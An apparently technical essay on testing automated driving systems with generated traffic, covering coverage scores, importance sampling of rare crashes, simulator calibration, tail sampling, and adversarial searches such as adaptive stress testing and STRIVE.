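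Precision and recall compare samples directly. Precision is the share of generated scenes that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real scenes that resemble generated ones. A generator that produces only realistic car-following scenes has 100% precision but low recall. Similarity is commonly judged by representing each scene as a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space. Each generated scene is then surrounded by a ball that extends to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, and a real scene counts towards recall if it lies inside any ball.

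Precision judges only the generated samples, so it cannot detect a type of scene that the generator never produces. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports an image test in which the synthetic images contained no trucks. As trucks were added to the real images, the paper's coverage score fell, as it should, but a density score, which also judges only the generated samples, remained stable.

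Recall scores can also be too high. *CADMA* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with seven clusters, in which the researchers gradually moved the generated samples from six clusters into the seventh. True coverage fell from 100% to one seventh, but several established recall scores stayed high even after most of the samples had moved. A known weakness of the ball method is that an isolated sample has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, so a few stray samples can appear to cover a wide region.

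Even an exact recall score is an average over real scenes. If the missing types make up 0.4% of those scenes, recall is 99.6%, whether those types are harmless or deadly. The score also depends on the numbers that describe each scene. If those numbers leave out the direction of travel, a car on the wrong side of the road may look like ordinary traffic.

### What happens in a new city?

A maker expanding to a new city may have a generator but few local recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* took simulated drivers trained on 3,200 scenes from Boston and tested them on scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. They left the road in 36% of the test scenes and reached their goals in 42%, compared with 55% reaching their goals for drivers trained on the same number of Singapore scenes.

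Much of the gap closed without any local recordings once the Boston model's simulated drivers had practised among copies of themselves on Singapore's map. They then succeeded in 87% to 94% of the scenes and left the road in only 0.9%. Their realism score rose from 0.68 to 0.76–0.77, compared with 0.70 for drivers trained on Singapore recordings. The researchers add that local driving culture is hard to learn from a map, and that incomplete maps can leave out situations such as kerbside parking.

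*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a model trained at one intersection and tested at another. On all five measures of how vehicles interact, the model matched real traffic at the second intersection more closely than an earlier leading model trained on that intersection's own data. This is good evidence that a model can learn ordinary interactions between drivers at one site and reproduce them at another, although it comes from only two intersections.

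Neither experiment measured how many of Singapore's rare traffic situations the model could produce, and a high realism score is weak evidence about them. To claim coverage of Singapore, the maker needs held-out recordings from there.

### The case for generators

Defenders of generators can reply that a catalogue also omits modes, and usually more of them. Engineers write most entries about one or two other road users, while a generator can fill a junction with a dozen and produce combinations that nobody thought of in advance. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) simulates whole trips through a city, with vehicles entering and leaving the scene and traffic lights changing.

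A generator can also produce combinations missing from its training data. Suppose one scene in 1,000 has a cyclist running a red light and one in 1,000 has a bus pulling out. If the two are independent, they coincide in one scene in a million. A set of 100,000 recorded scenes would contain about 100 examples of each, but would have a 90% chance of containing no scene with both. A generator that has learned each behaviour may be able to combine them at about the right frequency. I think this is the best argument for generators, but it depends on the two behaviours actually being independent. If the bus hides the traffic light from the cyclist, the combination could be far more common than one in a million, and there are no recordings from which the model could learn this.

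Another advantage of a generator is that it produces each kind of scenario roughly as often as the model expects it in traffic, whereas a catalogue without frequency data gives a common cut-in the same single entry as a freak one. Developers sometimes give this up to get a larger share of dangerous scenes. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) combined about 10,000 real driving snippets with 10,000 simulated dangerous ones in its training data, and also curated about 500 real dangerous snippets. A model trained on such a mix may be better at producing near misses but, like a steered one, it no longer estimates how common they are.

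Generators can fill empty cells in a catalogue. *SevDiff* (2026) describes a model that tries to generate a conflict of a requested severity, based on time to collision. *ECoSim* (2026) describes a way to transfer a rare behaviour from one recorded scene to another. If a catalogue has no example of an abrupt cut-in at a roundabout, an engineer could use such tools to make one, then check that it is physically possible.

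Some coverage scores for generators do not measure how well a set of tests covers an ODD. *Learning from Risk* (2025) defines "long-tail coverage" as the share of generated scenes that pass three thresholds for unusual events, so a generator that produced the same near miss 1,000 times would score 100%. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates generation methods from 0.1 to 1 on six aspects, such as road types and the presence of pedestrians, and averages the ratings. The average may help an engineer choose a tool, but it does not measure the coverage of a particular set of tests.

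### Which claims survive

| Claim | Catalogue | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed condition and type has a test | Yes, and anyone can check it | Only after sorting the samples and filling the gaps |
| The tests span each parameter's range | Yes, for stated bins and combinations | For common values; rare ones need targeted generation |
| The tests represent at least a stated share of real encounters | Only with independent recordings from the ODD | Only with independent held-out recordings from the ODD |
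| No dangerous type is missing | No | No |

A catalogue supports the first two claims better, because an official can read the list and object to what it leaves out. For the third, a generator will often cover a higher share with less work, since it starts from recorded traffic and can vary it without limit. The maker still has to fix the categories before looking at the held-out recordings, and the result applies only to the roads and period those recordings came from.

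A maker might defensibly claim: "We recorded 10,000 independent encounters in this ODD in 2026 and used none of them to build the tests. Of these, 9,960 matched a tested type under categories fixed beforehand." The maker would then add the 40 unmatched encounters to the tests and would need new recordings to measure the improvement.

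## How is a failure rate estimated from generated traffic?

Tests can match nearly every recorded encounter without establishing the failure rate. To estimate the rate, a tester can draw short episodes of ordinary traffic from a generator, run the ADS in each one, and divide the number of crashes by the number of episodes. The relative standard error after k crashes is about 1/√k, or 14% after 50 crashes. An ADS that crashes in five of every million episodes needs about 10 million episodes to produce 50 crashes, and episodes without a crash take up nearly all the computing time. Importance sampling can greatly reduce that time.

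### Testing danger more often than it occurs

Let p(x) be the probability that the traffic model gives to episode x, and c(x) the probability that the ADS crashes in it. The crash rate is

R = Σ c(x) p(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by a second distribution, q(x), leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ c(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

This is now an average over episodes drawn from q. The tester can therefore choose a q with more danger in it, draw n episodes, and count each crash as p(x)/q(x) of a crash:

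estimate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all episodes that ended in a crash.

The estimate averages exactly R over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every episode in which the ADS could crash. The ideal q would generate only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal R, so one episode would be enough to give R exactly. Nobody can build this q without already knowing R, but most practical methods are designed to approximate it.

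Suppose a hard cut-in occurs in one of every 10,000 natural episodes. The tester raises this rate to one in 10 and changes nothing else. The next 10,000 test episodes include about 1,000 hard cut-ins, and the ADS crashes in 50 of them and in no other episode.

| | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight of a crash | What one crash adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 per million |
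| No hard cut-in | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 111 per million |

The 50 crashes give an estimate of 5 crashes per million episodes, with a standard error of about 14%. Plain sampling would have needed 10 million episodes for the same precision, 1,000 times as many as the tester ran.

### When the sampling overlooks a kind of failure

Suppose that one of the 9,000 episodes without a hard cut-in had also ended in a crash, perhaps because the ADS misclassified a shadow as an obstacle and braked in front of a lorry. That single crash would add 111 per million, 22 times the first estimate, and bring the total to 116 per million. The standard error would be almost as large as the new estimate.

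If crashes without a hard cut-in occur in 20 of every million ordinary episodes, there is an 84% chance that 9,000 episodes will contain none. The tester would then report 5 crashes per million, give or take 14%, with no sign that the true rate is 25. By the rule of three, 9,000 episodes without such a crash show only that the rate of these crashes is below about 333 per million. The thousandfold saving therefore applies only to crashes that follow a hard cut-in, and for all others the test is slightly weaker than 10,000 episodes of plain sampling.

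Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that a sampler can miss a whole region of failures while its observed error looks reasonable. Their example has failures at both ends of a bell curve and a sampler centred on one end. As an illustration, suppose the curve describes how assertively another driver behaves, in standard deviations from the average, and the ADS crashes with drivers above 4 or below −3. The true crash rate is 1,382 per million. A sampler centred on 4 will give an estimate of about 32 per million, because each draw has a one in 780 billion chance of landing below −3. A small observed variance is therefore no evidence that the sampler has reached every kind of failure.

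The estimate becomes reliable if the tester mixes several samplers, each centred on the most likely case in one region of failures, but this requires knowing all the regions. Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a neural network on a first batch of tests to find a region that contains all the failures and some safe cases, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. They guarantee that no failure lies outside the region, provided that making a failing case more extreme never makes it safe. An ADS that brakes for one cut-in and swerves for a slightly closer one may break this condition.

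### From single cut-ins to motorway traffic

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied importance sampling to cut-ins. They built their traffic model from 403,581 lane changes that sensor-equipped cars recorded in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The model described each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision, and the researchers skewed the last two towards dangerous values. They chose the amount of skew with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of cut-ins, picks out the dangerous ones, refits the skewed distribution to them with weights p/q, and repeats.

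Using importance sampling, Zhao and colleagues needed 364 simulated cut-ins to estimate how often a simulated car with cruise control and emergency braking would come too close to the other car, compared with 5,900 for plain sampling. They also report the difference in miles driven, 16.4 instead of 45,300, which is a reduction of about 2,800 times. Importance sampling accounts for only a factor of 16. The rest comes from simulating just the seconds around each cut-in, because the recorded cars met only one every 7.6 miles. A tester with an ordinary catalogue and exposure data could get that part of the reduction too. For crashes, which are rarer, the total reduction was about 11,700 times.

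The next step was to have a learned generator drive the other cars. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to imitate drivers on a California motorway, then simulated an ADS driving two kilometres among five cars controlled by those networks. Their sampler could change about 500 numbers, which included the cars' starting positions and speeds and the networks' weights. It learned to box in the ADS and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a much smaller gain than with three variables.

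Even that gain leaves out the simulations used to find the sampler. In the tests with a lidar-based ADS, O'Kelly and colleagues compared 100,000 simulations from the finished sampler with 100,000 plain ones, but the search for the sampler had taken another 500,000, in 100 rounds of 5,000. The sampler may also have overlooked some failures. When they counted every simulation with a time to collision below 0.19 seconds as dangerous, the sampler's estimate was 1,080 per million, while 1.3 million plain simulations gave 1,330 per million, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The gap could be chance, but a sampler that visits some kinds of failure too rarely would also give an estimate that is too low.

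Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, split one small probability into a chain of larger ones. If one episode in 10 reaches a certain level of danger, one in 10 of those reaches the next level, and so on, six steps lead to a probability of one in a million, and each step takes a modest number of tests. In their version the levels are gradual. Each distribution in the chain is the natural one with safe episodes discounted more heavily than before:

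ρₖ(x) = p(x) × exp(−βₖ × how far x is from failure),

where βₖ starts at zero and rises at each step. The program nudges episodes towards danger by following the slope of the safety score. It also trains a normalizing flow, the kind of model that Zwartsenberg and colleagues used to place cars, to make neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. In theory, the cost of a given precision grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure rate, whereas the cost of plain sampling grows with one divided by the rate.

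Sinha and colleagues tested this method on a simulated rocket landing, a racing game and toy problems, but not on road traffic. For a rocket that missed its landing pad 23 times in a million, the typical error was 105% with plain sampling and 10% with their method, using the same number of simulations. For one of the racing programs, the error fell from 98% to 35%. In a toy problem about driving a car up a hill, two simpler methods of the same family did worse than plain sampling because the failures formed a thin, curved region that was hard to explore. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the method explores each distribution thoroughly, so an isolated pocket of failures remains a problem.

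### Changing one car at a time

Importance sampling gets harder with more road users because the weight of an episode is a product of one ratio for every choice that the sampler alters. Let D measure the mismatch between q and the ideal sampler (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). The variance of a single test is at least

R² × (eᴰ − 1),

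and D adds up over all the altered choices. If each choice contributes 0.1, altering five choices requires at least 32 tests for a 14% error, and altering 100 requires at least 1.1 million.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering very little. (They are a group at the University of Michigan, separate from the team behind TrafficGen.) At every second of simulated motorway driving, their program scores each manoeuvre open to each nearby car:

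criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash with the ADS.

If any car has a positive total score, the program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest score. All other cars behave naturally. The program altered about 1.7% of the manoeuvres near one simulated ADS and 1.5% near another.

The program uses a simple stand-in model of an ADS to predict when the real ADS will crash. Because these predictions can be wrong, the chosen car still behaves naturally with probability ε. This keeps every possible manoeuvre in the test and limits the weight of each altered manoeuvre to 1/ε, or 2 when ε is 0.5. Failures that the stand-in does not predict are still infrequent in the test. If the real ADS cannot handle a manoeuvre that the stand-in can, that manoeuvre occurs at only half its natural rate when ε is 0.5.

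The first ADS needed 87,400 tests of 400 metres each, about 500 times fewer than the 43.9 million needed in natural traffic. The second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in one of every 22 altered tests, which corresponds to one crash per 1.54 million miles after weighting. The size of the reduction can vary. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test of the second ADS ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400.

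The group also checked for overlooked failures. It sorted the second system's crashes into five types, such as the ADS hitting the car ahead or both cars moving into the same lane, and the weighted rate of each type agreed with the rate in natural traffic to within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the sampler missed little in that simulator. However, the check required the plain simulation that importance sampling is meant to replace. That simulation was feasible, at about 65 hours on 500 processor cores, because the simulated cars chose one of 33 simple actions once a second. A tester whose simulator also generates camera images usually could not run that much simulation.

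In 2023 the group published a successor in *Nature* that uses dense reinforcement learning, in which the other cars learn only from the moments that matter for safety. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same technique. The Michigan researchers have also estimated a crash rate for Autoware, an open-source ADS.

### Unbiased for which traffic?

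Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, which means that on average they equal the crash rate in the traffic model. The model was based on Michigan motorway driving in dry daylight, and its cars chose their manoeuvres independently of one another. The researchers compared its speeds and gaps with real ones, but not its crashes. If the model is wrong, running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) distinguish modelling uncertainty from sampling uncertainty and note that running more and longer simulations reduces only sampling uncertainty.

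How far wrong could the rate be? Let r(x) be the probability of episode x in real traffic. Then

modelled crash rate − real crash rate = Σ c(x) × [p(x) − r(x)].

Since c(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest if the ADS always crashes in the episodes that the model produces too often and never crashes in the rest. It then equals the total excess probability, which is known as the total variation distance:

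d = ½ Σ |p(x) − r(x)|.

The same argument in the other direction gives the same limit, so the two rates differ by at most d. One can think of d as the smallest share of modelled episodes that must be replaced for the model to match real traffic.

Suppose the model is excellent and d is only one in 10,000, or 100 per million. An estimate of 5 crashes per million episodes is then compatible with any real rate from 0 to 105 per million. The real rate would reach 105 only with an unlucky pattern of errors, for instance if the model never produced the wrong-way drivers found in one of every 10,000 real episodes and the ADS hit all of them. If the ADS hit only a tenth of them, there would still be 10 extra crashes per million, making the real rate 15 per million, three times the estimate.

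Current generators are far less accurate than this. If an event's frequency differs between generated and real traffic, d is at least as large as that difference. AutoWorld has a collision rate of about 8% on nuPlan, while real traffic has almost no collisions, so its d is at least about 8%, or 800 times the value in the example. In their 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues still call the realism of road users' behaviour a fundamental challenge for traffic simulation.

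The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as if it could cause a crash. A model can get the colour of every lorry wrong without affecting the crash rate. It would be much more useful to show that the model estimates the frequency of every episode in which the ADS crashes to within a factor of two, because the crash rate would then be right to within a factor of two. But this is hard to show because these episodes are rare and have the fewest recordings, and the guarantee fails completely if the model leaves one out.

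O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when the traffic model is wrong, although the resulting failure rate is meaningful only if the model can be estimated from data.

### How NeuralNDE matches a real crash rate

One learned generator, NeuralNDE, does reproduce a real crash rate. It models a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor and produces 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km of driving, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*). Its developers, many of whom also worked on Feng and colleagues' test, present it as a better source of natural traffic for that kind of testing.

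At each 0.4-second step, a neural network predicts every vehicle's movement from the recent movements of all the vehicles. On its own, this network produces far too many crashes because its training data contain almost none to learn from. NeuralNDE therefore checks each prediction for collisions. It lets a predicted collision happen with a small acceptance probability, and otherwise uses a second network to change the vehicles' movements and prevent it. This second network was trained on a simple rule that pushes converging vehicles apart.

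The researchers set the acceptance probability by trial and correction:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate).

For example, if an acceptance probability of 10% gave 24.2 crashes per 10,000 km, the next attempt would use 0.5%. The researchers repeat this until the two rates agree, then adjust the probability separately for each type of crash. A type that is twice as common in the simulation as in police reports is accepted half as often.

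The crash rate and the mix of crash types are therefore inputs to NeuralNDE, so their agreement with reality shows that the calibration worked, not that the model could have predicted them. The evidence for the learned part comes from quantities that the calibration does not set directly. NeuralNDE closely matches the real distributions of speeds, distances between vehicles, and the gaps at which drivers give way. It also matches the distances and post-encroachment times in near misses, and the severity of crashes. Severity is the weakest evidence of these because it depends partly on the crash type, which is calibrated.

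The calibration also concerns crashes between human drivers, so it does not determine the crash rate of an ADS that replaces one of them. Two simulators could both produce 1.21 human crashes per 10,000 km. In the first, drivers make 100 dangerous moves over that distance, and other drivers fail to avoid a crash in 1.21% of cases. In the second, drivers make 2.42 dangerous moves, and half of them end in a crash. An ADS that avoids a crash after 90% of dangerous moves would have 10 crashes in the first simulator and 0.24 in the second. Near misses help distinguish the two simulators, so NeuralNDE's agreement on near misses matters more for testing an ADS than its agreement on crashes. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, which recordings of human traffic cannot show.

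The method also needs a place with enough crashes to calibrate against. This roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan and about 100 times as many crashes per mile driven as American roads on average, so collecting the same information at most other places would take far longer.

### Correcting a simulation with real driving

A maker with a small amount of real driving by the ADS can use it to correct a simulated estimate. Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method from 2023, does this with two sets of real encounters. In the large set, somebody else was driving, and the maker simulates what the ADS would have done. In the small set of n encounters, the ADS itself was driving, and the maker also simulates each of them. The corrected estimate is

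simulated rate in the large set + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) in the small set,

where an outcome is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the simulator misses some crashes, the second term adds them back on average. The large set has to consist of recorded encounters from the same ODD. If the maker uses generated traffic instead, the correction removes errors in how the simulator plays out an encounter but leaves errors in how often each encounter occurs.

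Control variates, an older technique, multiply the simulated outcomes by a coefficient chosen to make the errors cancel as well as possible. If the large set is big enough to ignore its own error, the variance falls to

(1 − ρ²) × the variance from real driving alone,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With a correlation of 0.9, the maker needs only 19% as many real encounters.

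The correction is very useful for common events. If the ADS brakes hard in one of every 100 encounters, estimating that rate to within 14% takes about 5,000 real encounters without the correction and about 950 with it. For a crash rate of 5 per million, the correction reduces the real encounters needed at the same precision from 10 million to 1.9 million, but the ADS would still have about ten crashes during them. The maker would also need to have seen real crashes to know that the correlation was 0.9.

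With a small sample, the correction can give false confidence. Suppose the ADS drives through 10,000 real encounters without a crash and the simulator predicts none. Every difference is then zero, so the correction and its observed standard error are both zero. By the rule of three, real crashes that the simulator fails to predict could still occur in up to 300 of every million encounters.

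## Does sampling unlikely scenes find failures?

Importance sampling makes dangerous episodes more common, but the tester needs some idea of where the danger lies. Tail sampling is meant to remove that need. Many learned generators can assign a likelihood to any scene, so the tester can run the ADS in the least likely ones. The rationale is that makers have already tested ordinary traffic thoroughly, so the remaining failures should be in rare scenes. The least likely scenes probably include many of those failures, but they also include a vast number of harmless oddities and most of the generator's mistakes.

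### Three ways to reach the tail

The simplest way to find unlikely scenes is to compute the negative log-likelihood of many recorded or generated scenes and keep those with the highest values. Tan and colleagues did this with SceneGen on the ATG4D recordings, after dividing each scene's value by its number of road users. They found a traffic violation by a road user with a negative log-likelihood of 21.28, compared with averages of 1.94 for vehicles, 6.90 for cyclists and 8.32 for pedestrians. If that road user was a vehicle, its density was about 250 million times lower than a typical vehicle's.

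A low likelihood can lead an engineer to a scene worth examining, but this is only one example. The main paper does not report how many of the other low-ranked scenes contained a violation, and the search did not run an ADS.

Dividing by the number of road users can also make an ordinary scene rank as less likely than one with a violation. An offender with a value of 21.28 among 19 typical vehicles gives the scene an average of 2.9, while an ordinary scene with ten typical vehicles and ten typical pedestrians averages 5.1. The values for vehicles and pedestrians are also in different units, because SceneGen assigns a bounding box to vehicles but not to pedestrians. Ranking each class of road user separately, and each scene by its least likely member, would avoid both problems.

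A tester can also raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature T, the program replaces every probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a token-based model gives three movements probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. At T = 2 these become 73%, 24% and 2.4%, so the rarest movement is 24 times as common. In an eight-second simulation with ten cars and 160 choices, the expected number of these rare movements rises from 0.16 to 3.9. Real danger often starts with one driver doing something strange in otherwise normal traffic. At the higher temperature, several drivers do strange things at once, which hardly ever happens on real roads. SceneGen's best-of-ten rule has the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues adopted it because the far tails of such models are unreliable and can produce degenerate scenes.

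Variational autoencoders and flows generate scenes from random numbers, usually drawn from bell curves. Each set of numbers is a point in the model's latent space, and a tester can look for unlikely scenes by choosing points far from the centre. With a flow, a distant point can still produce a fairly likely scene, because the scene's probability density also depends on how much the flow spreads out neighbouring points. Training rarely used such distant points, so either model may turn them into nonsense instead of rare traffic.

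### Why unlikely does not mean dangerous

A scene's likelihood depends on many things unrelated to danger, such as the number of road users. At SceneGen's average, a queue of 40 vehicles has a total negative log-likelihood of 78, compared with 21 for the lone offender. Dividing by the number of road users only partly fixes this, as in the pedestrian example.

Dividing by the number of road users prevents a change of units, such as the earlier one from metres to centimetres, from affecting the ranking, but a switch to a logarithmic scale can still change it. Suppose a model gives a car at 30 m/s a probability density of 0.002 per m/s and a car at 1 m/s a density of 0.01 per m/s. The fast car is less likely. If the engineer had described speed by its logarithm, each density would be multiplied by the speed, giving 0.06 for the fast car and 0.01 for the slow one. The slow car would then be less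 likely, although the traffic and the model's predictions are the same.

A further problem is that when a scene has many variables, almost all samples can lie far from the point of highest probability density. Take 100 independent variables, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every variable has its average value, and is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a distance of 10. Yet about 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre, and fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 5, because there is far more space at a distance of 10 than near the centre. In traffic, the centre would be a scene in which every car has exactly the average speed, gap and position in its lane, whereas real scenes always deviate a little in many ways.

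These small deviations can hide a large one. In the same example, the log-likelihood falls as the sum of the squared deviations rises, and that sum averages 100. Suppose one variable is five standard deviations from its average, which happens once in 1.7 million draws, and the other 99 are ordinary. The sum is then about 124, but around 5% of all samples have a higher sum because many small deviations add up. A tester who ranks a million scenes from least to most likely would therefore find about 50,000 ordinary ones ahead of the scene with the extreme event.

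### When strange inputs get a high likelihood

Tail sampling also assumes that scenes unlike the training data get a low likelihood, but this assumption can fail for images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension to describe new pictures of animals and vehicles but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over an image's 3,072 dimensions, the difference amounts to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for the house numbers. The researchers found the same effect with a variational autoencoder and with a model that generates images one pixel at a time. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to animals and vehicles.

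The flow never produced anything resembling a house number when sampled. Most of the same researchers explain this by the gap between the densest region and the region where samples fall. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), they propose a test that flags a batch of inputs if

|average negative log-likelihood of the batch − the model's usual value|

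exceeds a threshold, so a likelihood that is too high counts as suspicious too. The test caught several of the difficult cases, but its success with the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. It would not help with the 100 variables above. A sum of 124 is well within the usual range, so the extreme event would pass as typical.

Another explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, and corrects for it with an estimate of that complexity. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood itself is sound and that the problem is computing it from pixels.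 When they fitted a diffusion model to the features that a pre-trained network extracts from images, likelihood detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods.

This effect may be less of a problem for traffic scenes than for photographs. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) implies that the effect is rare in tabular data, and a list of positions and speeds is more like a table than like a photograph. However, researchers are still working on remedies. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most remedies for reducing what a model has learned to one or a few numbers, and instead compares likelihoods from many parts of the model.

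Likelihood is easier to interpret when every scenario has the same few parameters. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes fitting a separate flow to each logical scenario, using recorded American highway traffic. The flow's density measures how natural a concrete scenario is, and no scenario scores low merely because it is crowded. The tester uses likelihood to keep tests realistic, which is nearly the opposite of tail sampling.

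Even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes, crash data would still be scarce. *Simulating the Unseen* puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between one in a billion and one in a million. If the probability is one in 100 million, a billion recorded steps would contain about ten crashes, enough to estimate the overall crash rate to within about 32%. But we could learn almost nothing from ten crashes about which kinds are more likely than others. If a generator gives one kind of crash a density 1,000 times that of another, that ratio mostly comes from how the network extrapolates from ordinary driving.

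### Four scenes in three orders

The invented figures below show how much the choice of ranking would matter even if we knew the true frequencies and the true behaviour of the ADS.

| | Occurrences per billion episodes | Chance that the ADS crashes | Crashes per billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy of vintage cars, driving normally | 1 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| Wrong-way driver | 100 | 50% | 50 |
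| Hard cut-in | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Car ahead brakes gently | 100,000,000 | 0.00001% | 10 |

The order from least to most probable is vintage cars, wrong-way driver, cut-in, gentle braking. The order from highest to lowest chance of failure is wrong-way driver, cut-in, vintage cars, gentle braking. The order by probability multiplied by chance of failure, again from highest to lowest, is cut-in, wrong-way driver, gentle braking, vintage cars.

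An engineer looking for defects would start with the wrong-way driver, and one trying to reduce the crash rate would start with the cut-in. If a wrong-way crash did 30 times as much harm as a cut-in crash, both would start with the wrong-way driver. Neither has a reason to start with the vintage cars. Sampling unlikely scenes helps only to the extent that the ADS is more likely to fail in them, and a generator trained on human traffic has no information about when a particular ADS fails.

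### Searching for the likeliest failure

Several methods therefore run the ADS during the search and use likelihood to keep the result plausible. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The general account in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies it to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. As *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formulates the problem, the program must

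maximise P(whole sequence), subject to the last state being a failure.

At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's movement or a sensor error. The simulator returns the probability of that step and whether a failure has occurred. Over many runs, a learning algorithm improves the program's choices without needing access to the inner workings of the ADS.

Suppose sensor errors follow a bell curve and the ADS crashes once its errors add up to four standard deviations. One error of four standard deviations lowers the log-probability by 4²/2, or 8. Four errors of one standard deviation lower it by 4 × ½, or 2. The sequence of small errors is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the program would select it. Ranking by low likelihood would select the single large error instead.

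A variant called differential adaptive stress testing searches for failures that occur in one system but not another. A manufacturer could use it after a software update to look for cases that only the new version fails.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no ADS could avoid, and to find the same types repeatedly. Both problems arise because the objective is to find the most probable crash, even if that is a pedestrian stepping out a metre in front of the car. The objective gives no reward for finding a different but slightly less probable crash. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures.

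### STRIVE's search within a learned traffic model

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, combine the search with a learned generator. Their method, STRIVE, starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic. A variational autoencoder represents each car's future movement as a point in a latent space, and the program shifts these points until some car hits the one under test. A penalty keeps the cars close to normal driving:

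penalty = −(1/N) × Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ),

where N is the number of other cars, zᵢ is the latent point of car i and γᵢ is a weight. The weight is close to zero for the car nearest to a collision. Rempe and colleagues had to relax the penalty in this way because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard for any car to cause one. The learned model therefore keeps the surrounding traffic realistic but has little influence on the car that causes the crash. The movement of that car stays physically possible, since a simple vehicle model converts accelerations into paths, but its likelihood is no guide to how often people drive that way.

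The program then checks whether the crash was avoidable. It keeps the other cars on their new paths, searches for a path the tested car could have taken safely, and discards the scenario if it finds none. This removes many of the unavoidable crashes that adaptive stress testing tends to return. The check is still lenient, because the search uses the other cars' future movements. If a car swerves in the fourth second, a path that begins braking in the first second counts as a solution, even if no driver could have foreseen the swerve. Using a reference driver with a reaction time, like those in Regulation 157, would make the check stricter.

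Rempe and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner, the part of an ADS that decides how to move, and gave it perfect information about the other cars. It crashed in 1.2% of the selected scenes as recorded and in 27.4% after STRIVE altered them. STRIVE found a safe path for 86.8% of these crashes, so about 24% of the altered scenes contained an avoidable crash. Many of the crashes were head-on or from behind and exposed the planner's inability to change lanes, a real limitation that its designers already knew about.

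To see what the learned model contributed, the researchers compared STRIVE with a search that steered one chosen car directly, without the model. The tested car replayed its recorded path, and they counted only scenes in which both methods caused a crash. The attacking car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the direct search. The program found a safe path in 83.5% of STRIVE's scenarios and 73.4% of the direct search's. This is good evidence that a learned traffic model makes the attacks less crude.

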